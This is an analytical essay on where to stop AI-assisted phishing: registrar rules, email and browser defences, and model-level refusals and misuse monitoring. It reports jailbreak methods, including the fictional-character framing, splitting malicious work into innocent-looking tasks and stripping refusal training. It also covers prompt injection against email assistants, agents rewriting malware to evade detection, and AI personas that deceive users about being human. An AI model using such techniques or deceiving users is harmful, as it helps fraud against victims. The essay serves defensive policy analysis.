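The study's most quoted result, the 49% increase in malicious domains, is often misquoted. It applies to discounts, while a one-dollar cut in the ordinary price is associated with an increase of only 6.6%. But the study's own abstract describes the 49% as the effect of lower registration fees, and Interisle repeats that description. If the distinction holds up, a registry worried about abuse should look at its promotions before its ordinary prices.

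Phishers generally buy cheap domains. In ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), phishing domains cost an average of $4.71 and legitimate ones $8.62, and nearly half of the phishing domains cost $2 or less. But a convincing name can be worth much more to an attacker. For example, someone registered usps.bar at a registrar that charged $69 for it.

ICANN warns that the percentages are correlations and don't establish what causes abuse. For example, free certificates are unlikely to drive phishers away, because phishers want certificates to avoid triggering browser warnings. More likely, the registrars that include free certificates differ from the others in some way that the 14 features don't capture. The figure for free web hosting is also uncertain, because only 254 of the 14,474 domains came with that offer. The 63% for restrictions combines 14 different rules,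 so a registry can't use it to estimate what an identity check would achieve on its own.

The regression also counts malicious domains without allowing for how many domains each pair sells in total, and a good discount attracts more customers of every kind. Nosyk and colleagues therefore ran a separate analysis comparing the malicious domains with 15,400 legitimate ones. Each extra dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by only 1.3%, while restrictions lowered them by 19%. Price, payment method and speed of suspension made no clear difference. Discounts and restrictions do seem to affect phishers more than other customers, but the effects are much smaller than the headline figures.

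I would also not rely heavily on the finding that fast suspension fails to deter phishers. Nosyk and colleagues' explanation is plausible, since a page can collect plenty of card numbers in an hour. But they excluded every domain that wasn't suspended within a month. If a registrar never suspends anything, which is presumably what phishers like best, all of its domains would be missing from the data.

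### Less abuse, or abuse that moved

Even a perfect comparison between registrars can't show whether identity checks prevent phishing or just move it elsewhere. Say two registrars each sell 100 phishing domains a month, and 46 of those sales move from one to the other when the first introduces identity checks. The strict registrar now sells 54 and the lax one 146. A comparison would show 63% fewer phishing domains at the strict registrar, the same figure as in *INFERMAL*, but the total would still be 200 and the public would be no safer. To detect this, researchers have to track the total as the rules change.

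A higher price and stricter identity rules drove spammers away from China's .cn, but did not keep abuse down. Domain Brief reports that in the year to August 2026, .cn had 1.7 million domains on Interisle's list of those reported for attacks, more than any ending except .com and .top. ICANN notes that .cn remains among the most abused endings though it still requires identity verification, while .dk has the same requirement and reports little abuse. It attributes the difference to how well a registry carries out the checks and to the conditions it operates in. Attackers can also use stolen identities, and a registry that accepts a scanned document without checking who sent it may be accepting many of them.

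The end of Freenom's free domains ought to be a better test, because it removed an enormous supply at once. Freenom ran .tk and four other country endings and gave most names away. At one point it accounted for 28% of all malicious registrations, according to Nosyk and colleagues. It stopped taking new registrations in 2023. The following July, Interisle announced that phishers had sharply increased their use of subdomain providers, in CircleID's *Phishers Exploit Cybercrime Supply Chain Despite Availability of Effective Countermeasures* (2024). This looks like displacement from free domains to free hosting. The longer series from Interisle's annual supply-chain reports is harder to read:

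| Report | Domains in attacks | Of these, bought in bulk | Free-hosting subdomains in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.8 million | 1.5 million | 0.5 million |
| 2024 | 8.6 million | 2.6 million | 1.2 million |
| 2025 | 19.5 million | 7.3 million | about 0.7 million |
| 2026 | 23.7 million | 11 million | 1.1 million |

(Interisle's 2025 release gives no figure for subdomains; the one here follows from the 67% rise it reported a year later.)

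The domain figure never fell, as it would have if attackers had only been swapping domains for subdomains. In the 2024 report both figures roughly doubled, so some phishers may well have moved from Freenom to free hosting, but many others were buying more domains than before. In the 2025 report, subdomains dropped by over 40% while domains more than doubled. Strutt and Piscitello attribute the drop largely to Google's Blogspot service, and the recovery in 2026 to other providers. Phishers who had used Blogspot may have switched to buying domains, but it is equally possible that the two changes were unrelated. The series does show that ending Freenom's giveaway did not reduce the overall supply for long.

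A newer count makes free hosting look much more important. In CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not*, Mohamed Hamed, who runs PhishEye, found that 31.3% of 29,300 phishing addresses first seen between July and October 2026 were on hosting platforms. In Interisle's 2026 figures, subdomains make up less than 5% of the names used in attacks. The figures probably differ because Hamed counted only phishing, mostly through feeds that record full web addresses, whereas Interisle also counted spam and malware and took most of its data from lists of whole domains. For phishing, Hamed's share is more relevant. But a single count can't show that phishing "has moved", and by Interisle's figures attackers used slightly fewer subdomains in 2026 than in 2024.

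Hamed's data also support the supply argument. Four companies, Google, Cloudflare, Vercel and GitHub, hosted 83% of the phishing on platforms, which makes this hosting far more concentrated than domain sales. Phishers like these services because people trust the parent name and company filters allow it, the certificate is free and, at Vercel for instance, an AI tool will build the page. But each of the four can delete a single page, so a phisher who leaves a lax registrar for one of them isn't necessarily safer.

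Some attackers spread their domains across registrars before anyone forces them to move. FUNNULL split consecutively numbered domains this way, buying 00035.pink to 00043.pink from one registrar and the next 56 names from three. No single registrar could see the whole pattern, although the registry for .pink could. On 29 May 2025 the US government sanctioned FUNNULL, which made it illegal for American companies to deal with it. FUNNULL then registered thousands more .loan domains, including large sets at American registrars. The sanctions had not displaced it from those registrars, which were still selling to it, presumably because they didn't know who the customer was.

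Rules at one registrar, or for one domain ending, mostly protect the reputation of the company that runs it. If rules covered every registrar, attackers could still use hacked websites, free hosting and stolen identities, but all of these take more work than buying 500 domain names through an API. Nobody has been able to observe whether that extra work would be enough to reduce fraud, because no such rules have existed.

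### The registrars' reply

Companies that sell domains and hosting dispute how far anyone can act on Interisle's numbers. Christian Dawson, who heads i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, set out their position in *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* (CircleID, June 2026). Dawson calls the research on bulk buying useful. But a blocklist is meant to help a mail server or browser decide what to trust, and Dawson doesn't consider a listing evidence that a registrar should take a domain away. Many of Interisle's listings also fall outside the categories of abuse that ICANN's contracts cover.

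A mail filter that wrongly distrusts a florist's domain sends some messages to the spam folder, which is much less serious than suspending the domain. Interisle describes the error rates of its blocklists as quite low but doesn't give a figure. With 8.5 million listings, an error rate of 1% would mean 85,000 wrongly suspended domains. *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*, the reply Interisle's researchers published in CircleID in July, argues that blocklist data are reliable and that policymakers should pursue prevention alongside clean-up. The argument for prevention seems to me the stronger, because a check at the sale doesn't need the same standard of proof as a suspension. A customer who has to show identification before buying a fiftieth domain loses some time, but no website is taken offline.

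Cost is a better objection to checks of that kind. A registrar that sells a domain for 75 cents, as the Japanese company GMO did with .bond in late 2025, cannot pay someone to look at a passport. It would have to give up the business or raise the price, which honest customers would pay too. The share of honest customers varies by registrar. GoDaddy sold about 20 ordinary domains for every malicious one, so a check on every sale would fall overwhelmingly on honest customers, while at NiceNIC it would fall mostly on criminals. The burden on honest customers is one reason to check bulk buyers first.

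There is some evidence that a domain registry can grow without attracting many criminals. The number of .xyz domains nearly doubled in 2025, to 8.7 million, yet only 3.8% of the new ones appeared on blocklists, a lower share than for .com. Interisle could not determine how the registry achieved this.

Nobody has measured how many legitimate customers strict rules drive away. ICANN writes that the restrictions in *INFERMAL* did not appear to deter legitimate customers, and takes this as a sign of a good trade-off. Nosyk and colleagues are more cautious, saying that a demanding process may put off people who want a quick one. Their data include only registered domains, so a small business that gave up halfway through the form would not appear in them.

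Identity checks can also reduce privacy. Most buyers can now keep their names out of the public record. Free privacy services were available for 96.6% of the phishing domains in *INFERMAL*, and the same services protect people who run support groups or criticise their government. A registrar can verify customers without publishing their names, but it then holds a file of names and identity documents. A court could demand that file, or a thief could steal it and use it to pass another registrar's checks.

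## The case for stopping it at the inbox and the browser

A fraudster with a stolen passport may get past a registrar's checks and buy a domain for the Northway page. The notice still has to get through the recipient's email provider, and the link has to open in a browser. Between them, the email provider and the browser can check the finished message, the server that sent it and the page it links to, evidence that neither the model's developer nor the registrar had. People who favour controls at this stage say that you can't reliably tell a fraudulent notice from an honest one without that evidence.

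### An ordinary email with a bad link

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*. They start by observing that a phishing email is an ordinary email. It might contain an urgent deadline and a link to open. The harmful content is in the linked page or the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model could therefore refuse all phishing only by refusing to write emails, which would also block a lot of honest marketing.

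The fraudster doesn't need to jailbreak the model, because asking for a redelivery notice breaks no rule. This argument would therefore hold even if developers eventually fixed jailbreaks, which Narayanan and Kapoor think might happen. They see the same problem with disinformation. A propagandist could ask a model that never writes anything false to summarise real news stories, then add the misleading context.

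They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and blocklists, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. An attack on a company's employees might involve searching social media, choosing targets, writing to them and using any passwords the targets give away. Each task can look innocent, and only the attacker's software connects them. A developer could give the model more context, such as wide access to the user's personal data, so that it could judge the user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because it would create a new way for that data to leak.

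The argument works best when the model does one small job at a time. If a single AI agent writes the Northway notice and builds the page that forwards card numbers, the agent's operator can see the malicious part. Attackers now delegate this much. *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary of cases in which agents handled reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft while people chose the targets and reviewed important results. Attackers can still divide the work among several models, though some may not take the trouble.

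### What they would still do at the model

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Their main example is AI-generated sexual material depicting children, which they want models to refuse to make. (They originally listed non-consensual sexual images of adults as well, then withdrew the example because a model can't tell whether the person consented.)

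They also see value in the account monitoring described earlier, especially after a real attack, which may reveal what an account's requests were for. The risk of suspension or prosecution might deter some people. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and for reporting misuse.

In 2024 they complained that developers published too little for anyone to know how well this monitoring worked. Anthropic has since published a long report on the misuse it detected, which Schneier discusses, but we can't tell from it how much misuse the company missed. Cutting off access to the model also doesn't always stop the harm. According to the report, some surveillance systems kept running on their operators' own machines after Anthropic did so, and a finished phishing page would likewise stay online.

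Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society, and this matters more than their other concessions when choosing between controls. Now that anyone can fake a realistic video, everybody has to find other ways to judge whether one is genuine. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the burden of harmful uses, since developers profit from the good ones, but they see no legal tool to make developers do so.

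### Marginal risk

Whether a model needs restricting also depends on how much it adds to what criminals could already do. This addition is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing it when a developer releases an open-weight model. For the Northway fraud they would go roughly like this:

1. Describe the threat: a small-time fraudster who wants card numbers.
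2. Estimate how much parcel fraud happens without the model.
3. Find out how well existing defences, such as spam filters, deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that the model leads to more successful fraud, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using AI themselves.
6. State the assumptions, for example that writing the notice used to be a serious expense.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. One was a 2023 paper on spear phishing by Julian Hazell, who also co-wrote the model-restriction framework described earlier. The paper identified the threat clearly but didn't examine whether AI-written emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Without that step, a convincing email is evidence of how well the model writes, but it doesn't establish that more people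 will lose money. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed.

The marginal risk from AI can still be significant even if filters treat human and AI messages alike. Suppose a filter stops 90% of Northway notices, whoever wrote them. If AI lets fraudsters send twice as many, twice as many will arrive, even though the filter is just as accurate. The marginal risk is small only if the volume and persuasiveness of the messages stay about the same or the defences improve to match.

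Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, observes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for a few years without revolutionising attackers' operations. This is a practitioner's impression, not backed by counts, but it is a reason to ask for evidence before assuming that better-written emails have greatly increased fraud.

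Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and covers only risks that someone has already thought of. The second limit matters because the field moves fast. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

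### Rescorla's route to the same conclusion

Eric Rescorla (2026), an internet security engineer, also recommends concentrating on the later stages, but for a different reason. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, he considers the safeguards on hosted models modestly effective and easy enough to get round. In one published example, the user asks the model to describe Bob, a very convincing character in a novel who works for a ticket company. Two requests later, the model writes a message from Bob offering Alice exclusive concert tickets in return for her credit card details.

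Open-weight models make evasion easier still. Users can reverse their refusal training with little loss of ability, and models modified this way are widely available. Rescorla argues that model-level controls at best force a capable attacker to supply computing power and accept slightly weaker results, which hardly matters for a fake courier notice.

Rescorla's argument would hold even if models could recognise phishing perfectly, because attackers could choose a model that didn't refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even if there were no open-weight models, so anyone who wants to rely mainly on refusals has to answer both. Neither argument rules out that refusals hinder casual offenders, and *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly says they do.

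### How the defences work

When the Northway notice arrives, the recipient's email provider can check where it came from using three standards. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature, which the provider checks against a key published under the signing domain. But the domain that passes either check may differ from the one the recipient sees in the "From" line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) therefore requires the "From" domain to match one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets its owner ask providers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

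If the real Northway uses a strict DMARC policy, a fraudster will struggle to deliver mail that appears to come from its domain. But they can buy "northway-redelivery", set up all three standards correctly and pass every check, because sender authentication establishes only which domain sent a message, not whether its owner is honest.

Email authentication gives the provider a reliable name to which it can attach a sender's history. This history, called sender reputation, includes how long a domain or server has been sending mail, how much it sends, and how often recipients report it as spam. A week-old domain that suddenly sends 50,000 messages will look suspicious even if the messages are polite. Attackers get around this by sending from hacked accounts or through mailing services with good reputations.

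The provider can also open the link in an isolated browser and run attachments on a disposable virtual machine. Some services replace each link with one of their own so they can check the page again when the recipient clicks. Attackers respond by hiding the page. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a campaign against tens of thousands of users that placed several CAPTCHA tests and intermediate pages in front of the fake page. These kept automated scanners out and made the process look more official. Attackers also hide links in QR codes, which require the scanner to find an address inside a picture. QR codes were the fastest-growing method in Microsoft's data for early 2026, according to SecurityBrief US.

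If a provider recognises a malicious message only after delivering it, the provider can still remove the message from inboxes where nobody has opened it. SQ Magazine reports that Microsoft advises its customers to turn this feature on.

The browser can separately catch the page by checking its address against a blocklist. Browsers commonly convert the address into a short code and compare part of that code with the codes on the list, so the list's operator doesn't have to learn every page a person visits. The check works the same way whether the link came by email, iMessage or QR code.

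Passkeys protect people who have already reached a fake page. The Microsoft campaign ended in a genuine sign-in, but through the attackers' server, which sat between the victim and the real site. In this kind of attack, the server passes along the password and any one-time code, then keeps the token that the real site uses to recognize the user as logged in. A passkey is a secret key stored on the user's device or in a password manager and tied to one site's domain. To log someone in, the site sends a random challenge and the device signs it with the key. The browser won't use the key at any other domain, so the attackers' server gets no signature to pass along.

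This wouldn't help the Northway victim, since a card number works wherever someone types it. The bank-app login described earlier is the nearest equivalent for cards. Passkeys also don't stop device code phishing, a newer trick that Microsoft has seen early signs of. The victim logs in at the real site, where the passkey works normally, and enters a code that authorises the attacker's device.

| Control | What it examines | Does better AI writing weaken it? |
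|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Wording | Yes |
| The recipient's own judgement | Wording and appearance | Yes |
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | The sending domain | No |
| Sender reputation | The sender's past behaviour | No |
| Link and attachment scanning | The page or file | No, though AI can vary the page's design |
| Browser blocklist | The web address | No |
| Passkey | The domain asking for the login | No |

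AI does weaken checks on wording. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that AI-written phishing emails resembled legitimate ones more closely than traditional phishing emails did. AI-written emails also lack the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give phishing away. Text filters can adapt to some extent. The one in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) classified 94.26% of emails correctly. But *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a finding that established detectors, including Gmail's spam filter, became substantially less accurate when a model rephrased the emails. If that finding is right, even filters with plenty of other evidence have been relying on wording more than the table might suggest.

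### Cheap attempts

When a filter blocks an email, the attacker has spent almost nothing on it and can try again. Sending is also fast. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes an automated fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That averages fewer than two people per organisation, so a company looking only at its own mail would have had little chance of noticing a pattern, while a provider that handles mail for thousands of companies would have had a much better one.

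High coverage can still make a fraud unprofitable. Suppose each tailored email costs one cent to write and send, and one in 100 people who receive it loses $300. If the filter stops 90%, the fraudster has to send 1,000 emails to find a victim, which costs $10. At 99% the cost is $100, and at 99.9% it is $1,000, more than the victim loses. But if a generic notice costs a hundredth of a cent and succeeds as often, finding a victim costs only $10 even at 99.9%. Stopping that fraud also requires controls that raise the fraudster's other costs, such as the domain or the sending account.

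### When there is no link to check

These defences are well suited to links, which featured in 78% of the email threats Microsoft detected in the first quarter of 2026, according to SecurityBrief US. Business email compromise, in which an attacker poses as someone like a manager or supplier and asks for a payment or confidential documents, is harder to stop. SC Media reports that 82% to 84% of these emails were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?", sent to start a conversation before asking for anything.

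Such a message has no page for a scanner to open and no address for a blocklist to match. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context applies to the filter as well, because the attacker hasn't made the fraudulent request yet. The filter can check whether the sender has written before, or whether the address only resembles the manager's, but neither check helps if the attacker has broken into the manager's real account. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million of these attacks in the quarter, against 8.3 billion phishing threats, but these counts don't show how much money victims lose to each kind.

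The browser can still check a link in an encrypted message, but a phone call may leave it nothing to check. Rescorla cites a mother who paid $15,000 after a caller with a fake version of her daughter's voice claimed to be in legal trouble. Phone networks can often authenticate the calling number with a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which makes it harder to impersonate a known number. But the system can't verify the voice, and a caller can explain an unfamiliar number by claiming to have lost their phone. Rescorla recommends wider authentication and clearer warnings about unverified calls, but doesn't expect a complete solution.

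Attackers can also target AI assistants that read email by sending a message with instructions for the assistant to follow, such as forwarding the user's other emails to the attacker. Rescorla says nobody knows how to prevent this reliably, so an email provider that gives an assistant access to the inbox has to limit what the assistant can do there.

### Who has to do the work

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued for spreading the work of stopping misuse across society, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They argue that restricting models relies on a single chokepoint, and that one breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it. They admit governments have been poor at spreading the work, which requires funding and cooperation among many agencies and organisations. Restricting models is politically easier because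 most of the burden falls on AI companies.

Phishing is a relatively favourable case for stopping misuse at the delivery channel, because a few companies run most of the world's inboxes and browsers, and one improvement to a filter or blocklist can protect hundreds of millions of people. DMARC and passkeys spread more slowly, because every courier has to set its own DMARC policy, and every bank or shop has to add passkeys to its own login and persuade customers to use them. A courier has a weak incentive to hurry, since scammers who impersonate it usually steal from other people.

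## Can a model tell misuse from ordinary use?

If banks and couriers are slow to protect their own customers, it matters more whether a model could have refused to help the fraudster at the start. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it could, because a request for a redelivery notice doesn't show what the notice is for. Rescorla adds that a fraudster refused by one model can use another. Anderljung and Hazell put more trust in the company that runs the model, because the company can see everything an account has asked for.

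These are partly disputes about facts, and since 2025 researchers and developers have published evidence on them.

### Asking for a phishing email

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model received 40 requests for messages aimed at older people, and another model judged whether the replies contained phishing material. Ten requests were explicitly for phishing, ten described the message without stating a criminal purpose, and the other 20 were worded to persuade the model not to refuse.

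Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. The other four models each complied with at least one type of request at least 70% of the time. Meta's model wrote an invitation to a free coffee in response to a request whose stated goal was to scam people for money. All six models are more than a year old, so these rates don't show how current models behave.

One of the ten requests with no stated purpose asked for a message from a grandchild in distress who needs a grandparent to send money quickly. The judge's instructions treated writing such a message as a failure, but a grandchild who really needed money could make the same request. Heiding and Lermen say that content alone generally can't reveal a message's purpose. Their test also contained no honest requests for comparison, so a model that refused to write any email would have got a perfect score.

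Chatbots refused more often when the user admitted to the fraud, which a real fraudster has no reason to do. Reuters journalists, working with Heiding, tested six chatbots. According to their story, carried by Carrier Management (2025), Grok wrote a malicious email while warning against using it, and the other five mostly refused when the reporters made clear that they intended to defraud older people.

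### Who clicks

The Reuters reporters had the chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people, according to MediaPost. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of the volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email sent. Emails from Meta's model drew 8 clicks in 91 attempts, while those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none in 73. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual. The test included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether the chatbots did better or worse than a criminal would have.

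An earlier experiment made that comparison. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people, recruited mostly around universities, into four groups. The journal article is recent, but the emails came mainly from two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Emails | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing (control) | University volunteers | 12% |
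| Written by human experts | University volunteers | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI alone | University volunteers | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human help | University volunteers | 56% |
| Written by chatbots, with one template for many people | Older volunteers | 11% (4.5% of emails) |

With about 25 people in each university group, the difference between 54% and 56% amounts to less than one person. The large gap is between the control emails and the rest. The AI emails used facts about each recipient that the researchers' software had found online, so those facts may have mattered as much as the writing.

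How much the AI added depends on the attacker. A gang that already employed a skilled writer would mainly save on wages, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. A fraudster who couldn't afford such a writer would improve from roughly the control group's results to roughly the experts'.

The models sometimes resisted writing the emails but never refused to research the targets, even though the research may have been the step that contributed most to the attack. That is understandable, since a recruiter or journalist also looks up a person's job and recent work before writing to them.

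Heiding and colleagues also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect phishing in 381 finished emails. It was 97.25% accurate, with no false positives. So even a 2024 model could often recognise a phishing email that somebody else had written. Recognising a request to write one is harder, because the person asking can add the link and the sender's address later.

### One conversation and a whole account

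Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September threat report that Schneier discusses, describes misuse that was nearly invisible in each conversation but fairly obvious from outside. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised everyone on them as human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas using Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas sent about 2.4 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting.

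The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion or role-play app. They told the personas never to admit to being automated, but an honest role-play app might also want its characters to stay in role. Anthropic concluded that nobody could have seen the deception or the payments from a single exchange. But the studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and its developer documents described a feature that switched on only during app store review. An investigator with access to the whole operation had much better evidence than the model had during a chat.

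In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which the customer had disclosed a serious illness, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Missing context can't explain those cases. The model failed to act on information it had, which better training might correct.

Phishing cases show the same difference between open and disguised requests. An Iranian group used Claude to build malware and fake login pages, including an imitation antivirus page that sent passwords to Telegram. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did less well when the group divided the work into ordinary-looking web tasks. The group also spread its free accounts over 16 one-person organisations, so an analyst looking at one organisation would have seen only part of the work.

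People running a fraud also use chatbots for their office work, which can expose them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. Its members had the model draft internal notices and translate staff conversations, according to IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Some of what they generated concerned human trafficking. The staff notices would have been much clearer evidence of fraud than a single affectionate message to a stranger, which proves very little.

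OpenAI nevertheless began looking into the network only after a lead from WhatsApp. Outside evidence also helped in an earlier phishing case, where someone had reportedly used the email address behind one ChatGPT account to send phishing messages (OpenAI, *Cyber Operation*, 2025). A developer can't get that evidence from a conversation, however good its classifier is, so it needs email providers and security researchers to pass on what they find.

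Account evidence can point to the wrong person. In another of Anthropic's cases, attackers stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks, so their requests appeared under a legitimate customer's name. The person deceiving the victim may also have no account with the AI developer. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes a man held in a scam centre in Myanmar who targeted about 50,000 people in one month. He used software built on American AI models, and the models' developers presumably dealt with whoever had built the software rather than with him.

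### What developers catch, and when

Developers often detect a fraud only after people have fallen victim to it. According to a Reuters report by Sophia (2026), a fake dating agency that used ChatGPT to target Indonesian men was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says that the gang combined its own prompting with an automated chatbot.

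| Case | What the AI did | Known harm | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodian scam network | Fake identities, translation, advertising, office work | Total unknown; scammers mentioned losses of thousands of dollars | OpenAI |
| Fake dating agency | Advertising and chat | Probably hundreds of victims a month | Sophia |
| Dating apps | Building the apps and chatting to customers | At least 25,000 people contacted in two weeks | Anthropic |
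| Iranian phishing pages | Building and testing | Anthropic saw no live attacks run through Claude | Anthropic |
| Russian espionage | Nearly every step, from buying domains to sorting stolen data | Mail taken from at least eight organisations | Anthropic |

The Iranian case is the only one in which Claude's involvement ended before the live attack, and Anthropic's account doesn't rule out that the group used its finished tools elsewhere.

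These are also the cases developers chose to describe. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it found and aren't typical misuse. A fraudster who asks for twenty parcel notices and then leaves probably wouldn't appear in such a report even if Anthropic had caught them.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorts their activity by stage of attack. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in. Phishing fell by 8.6% between the first half of the year and the second.

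That fall is weak evidence that attackers were losing interest in AI for phishing. Guru and colleagues picked accounts with enough detail to classify, and someone who only wants polite emails leaves little detail. Phishers could also have moved to other models or become better at avoiding notice. The most alarming trend in the data is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, but part of that rise may come from better detection.

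Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the work of Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, as well as on misuse of Google's Gemini models. Investigators who start from a victim's computer can find attacks that no model's operator noticed. They still miss attacks that the victims never discovered, and they may not be able to tell which model the attacker used.

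### When one agent does the whole job

The Russian espionage group had automated most of a phishing campaign. Its AI workflows chose and registered domains, set up the hosting, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. If a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. The human operator mainly stepped in to revise the agents' instructions.

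An agent that did the same work for the Northway fraud would have bought a domain the courier doesn't own, copied the courier's page and set up the copy to send card numbers to a private chat. Hardly any legitimate business needs to do all three.

Attackers who split up a job to hide it, as the Iranian group did, have to assemble the pieces themselves, which is part of the work they would want an agent to do. It would be useful to know how many small-time fraudsters give up at that point.

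But more information doesn't guarantee more refusals. Heiding and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which safeguards tended to work less well when models acted as agents with tools. About 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic is still developing ways to recognise misuse that takes place over many automated steps.

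AI website builders have even better evidence, because the company that generates a page often also hosts it, as Vercel does. Attackers already use services of this general kind. Security Affairs' *Google*, a summary of Google's February 2026 threat findings, describes a phishing kit, COINBAIT, that relied on modern web tools and cloud services, and connects it to other scams hosted on AI services. Google responded by disabling the accounts it linked to the abuse.

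A builder can leave some decisions until the customer tries to publish. A student might copy a bank's login page as an exercise, or a company might copy one to train staff, and refusing to write the code would frustrate both. There are far fewer innocent reasons to put the page on the public web and collect strangers' passwords. Before publishing, the builder can check the finished page, its address and the account together, and ask for proof that the customer represents the bank. If it wrongly suspects a customer, the customer loses some time. The builder can also keep checking the page after publication and delete it, which a company that supplies only a model can't do.

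This check protects only against people who publish through the builder. If someone downloads the code and buys ordinary hosting, one company again generates the code and another hosts it.

### Where refused attackers go

Attackers already use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described this as increasingly common, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different steps. The Chinese dating apps used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models to produce pictures and suggest replies.

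In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform that resold model access to virologists sent a competitor's more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse. The platform's developer wrote an automated test that failed if such a question reached Claude. In another case, Anthropic's classifiers kept a bird-flu researcher away from its stronger models, and the researcher spent weeks using Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these older models gave limited, mostly clerical help. The refusals therefore achieved something in the second case but perhaps very little in the first.

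*PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) helps estimate how much a phisher would lose by moving to a weaker model. Ji and colleagues had 14 models build imitations of login pages from Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo, then ran the pages to see whether they would capture and store a password. Across all the models, 38.7% of the pages that loaded did. GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025, succeeded between 86% and 94% of the time, while "uncensored" models, which are open-weight models without the usual restrictions, rarely got above 45%. The researchers also tested 64 phishing kits that criminals had used, and 57.8% worked.

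GPT-4.1 did about twice as well as the better uncensored models, but it is less than twice as useful to a criminal, who needs only one working page to show to thousands of people. On average, getting that page takes 1.1 attempts at a 90% success rate, 2.2 at 45%, and fewer than seven at 15%. These figures assume that each attempt is independent and that the attacker tests the pages, since the most common fault was a page that looked fine but didn't save the password.

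Appearance may be a bigger handicap. Ji and colleagues asked 61 people to compare generated pages with the real ones. The average rating was only 2.02 out of 5, and the commercial models did best. The participants weren't deciding whether to enter a password, so we can't infer from the study how many victims a clumsy page would lose. An attacker who finds the generated pages too poor can rent a kit instead.

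Losing access to a mainstream model can still set criminals back. Most can't build their own, according to Security Affairs, and so depend on established services. One product, Xanthorox, was marketed as a private AI made for malware and phishing but ran on a mixture of commercial and open-source tools. A commercial developer that cuts off a product like that may inconvenience many criminals at once.

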